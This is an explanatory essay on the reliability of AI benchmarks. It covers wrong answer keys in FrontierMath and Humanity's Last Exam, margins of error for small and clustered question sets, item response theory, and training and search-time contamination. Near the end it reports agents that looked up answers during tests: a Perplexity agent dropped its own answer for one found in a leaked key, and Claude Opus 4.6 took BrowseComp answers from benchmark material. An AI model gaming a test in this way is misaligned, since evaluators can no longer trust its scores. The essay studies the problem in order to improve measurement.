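The best-known argument over a faulty generated set began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles that a program could make larger, and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. One puzzle asks how several actors and their agents can cross a river by boat. An actor may not be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The boat held three people in versions with four or more pairs.

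If the boat has three seats, six or more pairs of actors and agents cannot cross. Whenever there are agents on both banks, each bank must hold complete pairs, because an actor separated from their agent would be among other people's agents. Taking one pair over and bringing one pair back then makes no progress. To make progress, the boat must carry all the agents left on the near bank in one trip, so there can be no more than three of them. But the first trip that carries agents puts at most three on the far bank, and a pair must then bring the boat back, which leaves at most two there. With six pairs, at least four agents are still on the near bank, too many for the boat, whereas with five pairs there are three, who can cross together.

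Alex Lawsen pointed out the problem that same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. The models had scored zero on puzzles that have no solution. The grading program checked only the proposed moves, so a model that correctly answered that the crossing was impossible also scored zero.

The reply weakens only part of Apple's result. The puzzles with six or more pairs were unsolvable, so the zeros on them are not evidence about reasoning. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs and a two-seat boat, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Checking the puzzles with a solver would have shown which ones were impossible. With six pairs, there are only 8,192 ways to place twelve people and a boat on two banks, and a program can search them all almost instantly.

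### How many FrontierMath problems had errors

Expert authors and reviewers make mistakes too. Mathematicians peer-reviewed FrontierMath's problems, but when Epoch AI had a random subsample reviewed again, the second reviews found errors in about one problem in 20. In a later article, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI said it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

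The true error rate was much higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of problems. The rest of this table is calculated from the page's counts of problems corrected, removed and remaining.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems before the update | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
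| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems after the update | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

These counts don't separate wrong answers from unclear wording, so 42% is an upper limit on the share of wrong keys. It is still about eight times the rate that the second reviews found. A likely reason for the gap is that reading a solution is much easier than producing one. A reviewer who follows the author's argument may accept a false step in it.

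Grading stronger models has also exposed errors. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that staff found faults in two problems while grading GPT-5.2 on that tier. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 on its high setting should have received credit for both problems, and three other model versions, including GPT-5.2 on its extra-high setting, should have received credit for one. Each problem was worth about two percentage points, so the faults had lowered the scores of the first two versions by about four points and those of the other three by about two.

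The larger error rate of 42% also undermines a conclusion that Epoch AI drew from the assumed 10%. Models had by then collectively solved 57% of the problems. After allowing for errors and for problems that models might solve with more attempts, Epoch AI judged about 20% of FrontierMath to be out of reach. But if 42% of the problems are faulty and none of those could be solved, the models had already solved nearly all of the remaining 58%. That extreme is unlikely, because a good solver can still match the key to a badly worded problem, but the estimate of 20% no longer has much support.

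### What a 10% error rate does to scores

If a tenth of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong and a model never matches a wrong key, its score is 0.9p, where p is the share of questions with correct keys that it solves. A perfect model would therefore score 90%.

| Share of sound questions solved | Score | Share of marked errors caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54.0% | 22% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 36% |
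| 95% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 92% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 100% |

Wrong keys therefore matter most for the strongest models. When a model solves 60% of the sound questions, most of its marked errors are real, but when it solves 99%, most are mistakes in the benchmark. Wrong keys also make it harder to tell a good model from an excellent one. A model that solves 99% of sound questions makes a fifth as many real mistakes as one that solves 95%, but their marked error rates are 10.9% and 14.5%.

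If wrong answer keys lower every model's score by the same proportion, correcting them can raise the scores a great deal without changing the ranking. In the old version of FrontierMath Tier 4, 31 of the 50 problems needed no correction, so a model that solved every problem correctly was guaranteed a score of only 62%.

A weaker model can outscore a stronger one if it sometimes matches a wrong key. Keys usually go wrong through a plausible mistake, such as answering 60 when two touching cubes are missing, which a weaker model is more likely to make too. If a tenth of the keys are wrong and the 95% model matches two fifths of them, it gains four points and scores 89.5%, just ahead of the 99% model, which scores 89.1% if it matches none. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that flawed questions can promote weaker models in this way, and that developers may then fund the wrong ones.

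### Humanity's Last Exam and its successor

Estimated error rates for Humanity's Last Exam vary with the subject and with what counts as an error. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports on an audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, which checked 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. It used independent experts and Crow, an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. For the other 20%, the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question.

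An answer key that contradicts a published paper may still be right, because papers can be mistaken and a question may assume special conditions. Reviewers can check physics keys more directly, since they can often derive the answer themselves. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 multi-step physics questions with exact answers. In 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. The researchers later dropped 11 more questions, some of which were ill-posed or contradicted themselves. Three of the 11 described imaginary universes too loosely to have a single answer.

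HLE-Verified, a corrected release of the exam, covers all 2,500 questions. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on a method for using computing power while a model answers, reports that 668 of them (27%) are "gold", meaning they needed no repair and left no doubt, while 1,143 were revised and 689 remain uncertain. The share of revised questions is not the rate of wrong answers, because the audit also covered unclear wording and faulty explanations. The exam now exists in several versions, and a score reported under its name may come from a small part of it. The experiments in *ATLAS*, for example, used the first 100 gold questions.

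In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, replaced the exam in its index of model intelligence with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Models write their own answers, and a second language model marks them.

A refined set should have fewer errors, but the label "refined" does not specify how many. Scores put a rough upper limit on the error rate. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in the October tests. If 30% of HLE-Diamond's keys were wrong and models never matched those, the highest possible score would be 70%, and Opus 5.5 would have solved 97% of the questions with correct keys. That is implausible for a test designed to be difficult, so the error rate is probably well below 30%. Scores cannot show whether it is 2% or 10%. Measuring it would require specialists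 to solve a random sample of the 1,000 questions without seeing the key.

### Audits by people and by models

Auditors can check a random sample of questions or look for suspicious ones. A random sample gives an estimate of the error rate for the whole benchmark, but auditors spend most of their time on sound questions. Searching for suspicious questions finds more errors per hour but doesn't give a reliable error rate, because the remaining questions go unchecked.

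An auditor can find wrong or ambiguous answer keys with little manual work by running several strong models on every question and looking for cases where they agree with one another but disagree with the key. If five models all answer 72 to a question whose key says 78, a person should check whether the question is ambiguous or the key is wrong. The models may all have made the same mistake, so their agreement alone should not settle the answer.

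This kind of search is also biased in the models' favour, because it finds key errors that lower their scores but misses those that raise them. If both the author and the models overlook the contact between two missing cubes, the key and the replies are all 60, and the error goes unnoticed. Corrections from such an audit will almost always raise scores. Auditors can reduce the bias by also checking a random sample of the questions on which models were marked correct.

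Errors that give undeserved points are a familiar problem in programming benchmarks because the tests a program must pass serve as the answer key. *Every Benchmark Is Broken*, a LessWrong post, describes frequent trouble with wrong or insufficient tests in LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems. Wrong tests reject correct programs, while insufficient tests accept incorrect ones. The post's author found an AI audit fairly quick to run and thinks others could do the same on a large scale. The author also expects such audits to improve training tasks, which closely resemble benchmarks and reward models for wrong answers when the key is wrong.

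If one of the models being tested proposes the corrections, the new key may include that model's own mistakes. The person who settles each disputed answer should therefore see the conflicting solutions without knowing whether the original author or a model wrote them, and should be able to reject the question if both readings are reasonable.

Only people with access to a benchmark's questions and answers can audit it. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, so outside mathematicians can check fewer than 4% of them. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset. Benchmarks are becoming more private, with some exceptions such as HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or withheld answers.

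Outside reviews can partly make up for this. Epoch AI announced Benchmark Reviews, a programme that audits AI benchmarks and gives one of three verdicts: verified, flawed, or not enough information (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A verdict applies only to the version the reviewers saw.

Correcting a benchmark also creates a new test, so *Every Benchmark Is Broken* recommends detailed version control. When it switched to HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous and erroneous questions in its own test of factual knowledge and adopted a revised version of CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. Opus 5.5's 68% on HLE-Diamond, for example, cannot be compared with GPT-5's 25.3% on the original exam to measure how far models have improved. Measuring that would require running GPT-5 on HLE-Diamond, or re-marking both models' old replies on only the questions that the two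 versions share.

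## Coverage: what the questions sample and how precise the score is

Even with a faultless answer key, a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained. The compass-direction test has 5,760 questions, while a hand-written set might have 30. A larger set can have more breadth, meaning that its questions span more kinds of problem, or more precision, meaning that luck in the choice of questions has less effect on the score, but it doesn't always have both. Thousands of questions from one template can give a precise score for almost a single kind of problem, but thirty questions on thirty topics cover far more kinds with less precision.

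### A narrow range with known limits, a wide one without

When a program generates the questions, researchers can know exactly which problems it can produce. For example, a program that removes two cubes from a 3 by 3 by 3 block has 351 possible pairs to choose from, and a researcher can test a model on every one. Apart from changes between runs, the score is then the model's success rate on that whole family of problems. It doesn't measure how well the model handles folding, maps or shadows, because the program never produces questions about them.

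A person can write questions about all of these in an afternoon and add one about what a passenger sees when a bus turns left. But nobody, including the author, can say where that range ends or what share of it each kind of problem should have. Every margin of error assumes that the questions are a random draw from a larger pool. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this assumption explicit by positing an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. A program that generates questions from random parameters does have a pool, though a small one. The closest equivalent for a hand-written set is all the questions its author might have written, so the margin of error accounts for chance in which of those the author wrote, but not for how the author's habits shaped the pool.

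Planning helps a benchmark cover more kinds of problem. For spatial reasoning, an author can list types such as rotation, folding, counting hidden objects and following directions, and set a quota for each before writing any questions. Readers can then dispute what the list includes or leaves out.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, tries to measure a benchmark's breadth directly. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The team recorded which features each question activated and tracked how quickly the number of distinct features levelled off as it added questions. A benchmark is redundant if that number levels off early and is low relative to the number of questions.

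Across 17 benchmarks, this measure had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with a more computationally demanding measure, based on how well small random subsets reproduce the full benchmark's ranking. A benchmark's size was a poor predictor of its redundancy. GSM8K, with 1,319 school mathematics problems, was more redundant than a general-knowledge test of 3,000 questions, while SuperGPQA, with 26,529, had relatively little redundancy. MATH, a set of competition problems, also activated about 63% of the features that GSM8K activated, but GSM8K activated only 10% of the features that MATH activated.

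The rankings behind these results came from 26 training checkpoints rather than a range of finished models. An active feature may also reflect a question's topic more than the reasoning it needs. The measure is still useful for checking whether a new set adds anything to an old one. The team also points out that redundancy isn't a defect in itself, because measuring the same skill repeatedly makes the score steadier.

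### The margin around a small score

Suppose a model answers 18 of 20 questions correctly. Its score is 90%, but twenty other questions of the same sort might have given 80% or 100%. The textbook 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is

p ± z √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the score, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. For 18 out of 20 it runs from 77% to 103%, although no model can be right more than 100% of the time. A score of 20 out of 20 gives an interval of zero width, as if twenty questions had proved that the model never makes a mistake.

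The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The average of only twenty right-or-wrong results doesn't when the score is near the top of the scale. The formula also estimates chance variation from the observed score, so it underestimates that variation when a model scores high by luck.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, works the other way round. It includes each possible true rate for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that true rate. Solving for the two ends gives

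[ p + z²/(2n) ± (z/(2n)) √( 4np(1 − p) + z² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

The 95% Wilson interval for a score of 18 out of 20 is 70% to 97%. The lower end is 70% because, if the true rate were 70%, the standard error would be about 10 points, and the observed 90% would be about 1.96 standard errors above 70%. For 20 out of 20, the interval is 84% to 100%.

| Correct answers | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
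|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 88% to 92% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often the textbook interval misses the true success rate. They picked 100 true rates at random and simulated 200 tests for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. A 95% interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time. The textbook interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions and less often on smaller tests. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the results, also contained it too rarely. The Wilson interval performed well, as did a simple Bayesian interval that starts by treating all true rates as equally likely. For a score of 18 out of 20, the Bayesian interval is also about 70% to 97%.

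At 100 questions the textbook interval is only slightly off, so reporting it isn't badly misleading. The choice of formula matters at 20 or 30 questions, and hand-written sets tend to be about that small because good questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a contract-reading benchmark whose 510 labelled documents cost an estimated $2 million.

Covering more kinds of problem with the same number of questions makes a separate score for each kind less precise. If a benchmark has thirty questions, five for each of six kinds, a model that answers four of the five correctly has a Wilson interval from 38% to 96% for that kind. FrontierMath had about 300 problems in 23 categories when Bowyer and colleagues examined it, and some categories had fewer than three problems.

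Asking each question several times helps less than it might appear, because it averages out the model's inconsistency but not the luck in which questions the author wrote. In an example by Miller, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Asking every question twice then cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Twenty questions asked a thousand times would be about as informative as sixty asked once. On the same assumption, the five runs over SimpleBench's 213 questions produce 1,065 answers but give a score only about as precise as 456 separate questions asked once.

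### Two models on the same questions

Most readers want to know which of two models is better, and this takes fewer questions if both models answer the same ones. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 questions right and model B gets 70. If the two scores are treated as independent, the gap is 10 points with a margin of error of 11.9 points, so it could be due to chance.

A paired comparison looks at each question in turn and records +1 if only A got it right, −1 if only B did, and 0 if they did equally well. The standard error comes from these differences:

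SE = √( variance of the differences / n )

Suppose model A scores 80 and model B scores 70 on the same 100 questions. If A alone solved 14 questions and B alone solved 4, the margin of error on the difference is 8.1 points, so the 10-point gap is unlikely to be luck. If A alone solved 25 and B alone solved 15, the margin is 12.3 points, and luck could explain the gap. Comparing the models question by question helps when they mostly miss the same questions, which Miller expects even of unrelated models. It requires each model's answers to every question, and many leaderboards publish only totals.

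For very small sets, counting the disagreements is enough. If two equally good models disagree on five questions, the chance that the same model is right on all five is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. For six questions it is about 3%. By the usual 5% standard, a set of twenty questions can therefore separate two models only if their scores differ by at least six questions, or 30 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the three-question gap between first and fifth place on GPQA Diamond can't be significant, whatever the pattern of disagreements.

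Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. To detect a true gap of 3 points four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a paired comparison needs about 969 independent questions under fairly typical assumptions. Detecting a gap half that size would take four times as many. This is the best argument for large sets, and writing thirty questions carefully doesn't make up for having so few. A few clear failures on a small set can refute a claim that a model is reliable, but a small set can't rank models of similar ability.

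### 5,760 questions and 96 problems

The questions need to be independent, and in many large sets they aren't. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026), which reuses the compass test, calls its 5,760 questions "unique". Their wording is unique, but they amount to 96 distinct problems, counting the two directions of travel separately, with 60 versions of each.

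For a model that scores 60%, the margin of error would be 1.3 points if all 5,760 results were independent. If the model always got all 60 versions of a problem right or all 60 wrong, the test would have only 96 independent results, and the margin would be 9.8 points.

For cases between these extremes, survey statisticians use the design effect, the factor by which similarity within groups increases the variance of the score. For groups of m questions whose results have correlation r, it is 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective number of questions, which is how many independent questions would give an equally precise score.

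| Correlation between versions | Design effect | Effective number of questions | Margin at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,760 | 1.3 points |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 835 | 3.3 points |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 189 | 7.0 points |
| 1 | 60 | 96 | 9.8 points |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the effective sample 85% smaller than the number of questions. At 0.5, using 10 versions of each problem instead of 60 would cut the test to 960 questions and the cost of running o1 from $458 to about $76, while the margin of error would grow only from 7.0 to 7.3 points. The extra versions add almost nothing to the precision of the overall score, but they did expose the effect of irrelevant words such as "hiking".

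Nobody has to guess the correlation once the results are in. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, where a cluster is a group of related questions:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster. If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the error is larger than SE. If results within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the error stays close to SE.

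The correction was large on real data from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so its 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.28 between versions of one problem. If the compass questions were correlated to the same degree, the margin of error for a score of 60% would be 5.3 points.

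GPT-4.5 scored 83% in Cohn and Blackwell's test, failing only the road questions, and the margin of error on that score depends heavily on how the questions are clustered. The margin is 1.0 point if the questions are treated as independent, 7.5 points if they are clustered by the 96 problems, and 30 points if they are clustered by the six templates. The 30-point margin extends the interval past 100%, a sign that six clusters are too few for the formula. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that clustered errors are unreliable on small tests, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave trustworthy intervals at every size.

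The right margin of error depends on the claim. GPT-4.5's success rate on these exact 5,760 questions needs no margin for sampling, because the test includes all of them. A claim about how well it handles compass directions in general is based on six scenes. Adding more scenes would strengthen that claim, but adding more ways of moving would not.

Hand-written sets have clusters of related questions too. If an author's thirty questions are ten ideas in three versions each, and results on versions of the same idea have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 15. A score of 80% then has a 95% Wilson interval of about 55% to 93%, compared with 63% to 90% for thirty independent questions.

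### Difficulty and discrimination

A plain score counts every question equally, although a question that every model solves says nothing about which is better. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, estimates how informative each question is. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model answers correctly is

P = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−a(θ − b)) )

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. All three come from fitting the formula to a table of which models got which questions right. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The table shows two questions with a difficulty of 1.

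| Model's ability | Chance when discrimination is 2 | Chance when discrimination is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |

Fisher information measures how much a question contributes to an estimate of a model's ability. It equals a²P(1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. It peaks when that chance is 50%, and there a question with discrimination 2 gives sixteen times as much information as one with discrimination 0.5. One well-aimed hand-written question can therefore replace many mediocre ones, at least for models near its level.

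In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used this to choose questions for each model during the test. They fitted the formula to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks. Their method then gave a new model the most informative remaining question, updated its ability estimate and repeated, so stronger models got harder questions. They tested it on successive checkpoints of six models in training.

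One test of the adaptive method was how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests a similar ability. With 10 questions, the average error was 10.1 places, against 20.0 for the plain score on randomly chosen questions. With 500 questions, the errors were close, at 8.3 and 9.1. The adaptive method also picked fewer mislabelled questions without any screening for them, because a question with a wrong answer key usually does a poor job of separating strong models from weak ones. A random selection of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while the adaptive selection contained 0.01.

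Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, fitted the same kind of formula to much larger tables, including one with 2,211 models. For 500 competition problems, the estimated difficulty mostly rose with the human-assigned level, with exceptions in geometry and algebra. The ranking by ability differed more from the ranking by plain score when a benchmark's discrimination varied more among its questions.

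The theory works poorly for small hand-written sets because it estimates two numbers for each question and so needs results from many models. An author who has tested only five models cannot fit it. It is also weakest for new, stronger models. Hofmann and colleagues note that the fit assigns the same maximum difficulty to all questions that no earlier model solved, so the estimates do not distinguish those questions when a better model is tested.

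Choosing questions by discrimination can also narrow a benchmark's coverage. The version above gives each model a single ability, which Qu and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation for benchmarks that test several. If a set has 28 questions about arithmetic and two about folding paper, the folding questions may have low discrimination only because models that are good at arithmetic aren't necessarily good at folding. Deleting the least discriminating questions would then remove the only ones on folding.

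### How few questions preserve a ranking

Running a large benchmark is expensive, and researchers have found that a small subset of its questions often ranks models in nearly the same order as the full set. In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first removed near-duplicates. GSM8K, for example, has two problems about the same three lockers with the same proportions. One gives the smallest locker's size and asks for the largest, and the other does the reverse. They then used a search program to look for the subset that best predicted the full score.

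On HellaSwag, a test of about 10,000 questions on everyday situations, a subset of 400 questions kept every model within 5% of its true position in the ranking, and 200 kept every model within 10%. On a leaderboard of 400 models, 5% is 20 places, which is precise enough to sort models into tiers but not to choose between the top two. At the smallest size, 50 questions, selecting them by search helped less than expected. The typical error in the predicted score was 2.3 points, compared with 2.6 for random selection.

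Other recent results are similar:

- *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) removed questions that resembled others in meaning. Dropping 64% to 82% of them left the ranking almost intact, with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98, but the most aggressive cuts reduced it to between 0.67 and 0.81.
- *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found that 50 questions, about 0.3% of a benchmark for audio models, gave scores with a correlation of 0.934 with the full results. Each check used only six models, too few to say much about close rivals.
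- *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) chose whole datasets instead of single questions. Small selections often preserved rankings in language processing, but accurate predictions of the scores themselves needed larger ones.

These results do not show that any 50 questions would be enough. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) predicted full scores from 5% or 10% of the questions. The method chose questions that tracked the overall score without duplicating one another, then used regression to estimate the full score from the answers. Both steps needed earlier models' results on every question, which a new hand-written set does not have. The method outperformed its rivals when it had results from 30 earlier models, but struggled with very few.

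Preserving a ranking is also a weaker goal than preserving breadth. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (2026) treats what a reduced test retains as a separate question. *Qwen-Scope* suggests, based on its overlap figures, that a collection containing MATH could drop GSM8K and still separate models about as well. That may be true, but the collection would no longer reveal a model that solves competition problems but makes mistakes on simple ones. Similarly, a shortened compass test could leave out the road template, where models differed most from their usual performance. GPT-4.5 would then score 100%, and the result would not show the 960 questions it got wrong.

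## Contamination: leaked questions and training on the generator

All the margins of error in these calculations are valid only if the model has not seen the questions before. If it has seen some of them, a larger test only gives a more precise measurement of an inflated score.

Checking whether test questions appeared in a model's training data has become harder. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) explains that the designer of an evaluation used to specify both the training data and the test. Developers of large models now choose their own training data and often don't disclose it, while test writers often publish their tests, so usually only the developer can check for overlap.

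If someone posts the cube question online with its answer, 58, a developer may collect the page and train a model on the exact text. The model may also train on someone else's reworded version, such as one about sugar cubes. A model that can search the web may find the page during the test. Even if the author posts nothing, testing the model through its maker's service gives the maker a copy of the question. A developer can also write a program that generates removed-cube questions and train the model on a million of them, even if the author's own question is not among them.

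| Route | Fixed hand-written set | Generator that draws new questions for each test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies in training data | At risk once anyone publishes the set | Safe if the number of possible questions is very large |
| Paraphrases in training data | At risk, and simple text filters miss them | Mostly safe |
| Web search during the test | At risk if the answers are online | Safe, unless the generator's code is online and the model can run it |
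| Questions logged by the model's maker | At risk after the first test, even if unpublished | The next questions differ, but the logs reveal the template |
| Training on the generator | No generator exists, though a model can write lookalikes | At risk, and new questions do not help |

Generated questions are protected from leaking into training data only if the benchmark's makers keep generating new ones. ZebraLogic is a published set of 1,000 generated logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from clues. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in the public training data of the model Olmo 3.

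The copies were in the data for the last stage of training, which raised the model's ZebraLogic score from 28.4% to 32.9%. The stage before it, where the search found no copies, had raised the score from 18% to 28.4%. Leaked puzzles probably account for some of the last stage's gain, but most of the improvement came without them.

### Two cases of exact copies

An early test of how much leaked questions matter used GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. People wrote more than a thousand new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models on both sets. Yi-6B-Chat scored 43.7% on GSM8K and 35.7% on GSM1k, and Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 75.2% and 69.0%.

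Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, because the margin of error on each is under four points. The largest gaps are probably a little exaggerated, because a table sorted by gap puts the models with the worst luck on the twin at the top. A harder twin is also an unlikely explanation, because it should have lowered every model's score, and the leading models of the time scored only slightly lower on it or no lower at all.

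This check needs many questions. With thirty in each set and scores near 75%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points, so comparing a typical hand-written set with its twin would detect a leak only if it had a very large effect on scores.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real, already solved problem in one of 12 public Python projects. OpenAI helped create the benchmark but dropped it because, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many of the tests reject correct programs and models have seen some of the solutions.

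Faulty tasks and contamination make each other worse. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django, the project in question, had added a setting by that name in about version 4.1. Gains in the last few points of the benchmark therefore partly reflect what a model has memorized.

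To look for more leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the original fix, and a second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the task description and the exact code change.

The GPT-5.2 example is weaker evidence of contamination, because its hint included most of the task's title. According to the title, a function should not query the database when the username is missing, and a competent programmer could guess the fix from that. OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had seen at least some of the tasks, but it did not estimate how many or how much this had raised the scores. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases using the same questioning.

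### Paraphrases are harder to notice

Developers usually filter their training data by looking for runs of words that also appear in a test, but a paraphrase shares few of these with the original. Spiesberger and colleagues searched by meaning instead. They used a model to convert each text into a list of numbers, compared the lists, and had another model judge the closest matches. They found at least one text with equivalent or overlapping content in Olmo 3's data for 77.5% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming contest tasks, and for 100% of those in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

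Much of this overlap arises because MBPP's tasks are simple enough that different people will write the same exercise independently, not because the questions leaked in the ordinary sense.

Even a small amount of contamination can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were rewordings of half the questions in MuSR, a test built on murder mysteries. The model scored 66.4% on that half and 54.4% on the other. A model trained only on clean examples scored 50.0% overall. When they repeated the experiment with a Qwen model, scores rose again on the reworded half but not on the other.

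The clearest recent accident of this kind involved Soofi S, an open model for German and English that a German consortium released in July 2026. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, report that one training dataset was meant to contain only reworded practice questions from 25 standard tests, but also contained reworded questions from GPQA, in English and machine-translated German. The consortium's software chose files by their labels. GPQA has no practice questions, but its single file has the default label "train" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

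During the later part of training, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of 22 questions out of 198. The team saw nothing unusual because the rise was gradual and the model's score on a programming test rose 18.3 points over the same period. Outsiders found the questions by reading the published data.

The leak may not account for all 11 points, because another model made the same gain without one. Hugging Face's *Task-Seeded Synthetic Q&A Generation for Nemotron Pretraining*, a post about NVIDIA's training methods, describes Nemotron 3 Nano, whose architecture Soofi S copies. NVIDIA used a language model to write new questions modeled on the practice sections of about 70 public tests, then trained on them. The GPQA score rose from 30.8% to 41.9%, also a gain of 22 questions.

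NVIDIA says that it excluded all test questions, which is true only if it was not misled by the same label. If it did exclude them, practice on similar questions can produce a rise this large by itself, and nobody can tell how much of Soofi's rise came from the leak.

The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared. It now selects files from a checked list for each dataset, which deals with the cause. It also screens its training data for sequences of words that appear in its tests, but this would probably have missed most of the reworded and translated GPQA questions.

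The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that a separate evaluation on withheld questions confirmed the other results. Ellamind, the company that ran the evaluation, belongs to the consortium, so this is weaker than outside confirmation. Consortium members also argued that the incident shows the value of openness, which is fair, because a developer with closed data could make the same mistake without anyone outside finding out.

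### Answers found or left behind during the test

A model that never trained on a question can still look up the answer. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, recorded every page that three of Perplexity's search agents opened while taking public tests. For just over 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents opened a copy of the exam on Hugging Face that listed the answers. One agent discarded the answer it had calculated and used the one it had found.

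The affected questions might have been easier than the others, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points, which lowers the score on the whole exam by about half a point. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were 2.2 points apart. Copies on Hugging Face could therefore change the order only of models with very close scores.

When Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages older than the exam, scores dropped again, most visibly for Perplexity's Deep Research agent. Newer pages might quote the exam's questions, which could explain the drop, though some will also contain legitimate new research.

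In March 2026 Anthropic reported similar leaks from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Claude Opus 4.6, working as a team of agents, had taken 11 answers from material about the benchmark. According to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of the company's account, most of the contamination came from ordinary public sources such as papers and blog posts. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. This correction covers only leaks Anthropic's detector caught, and an earlier version of the detector had missed some.

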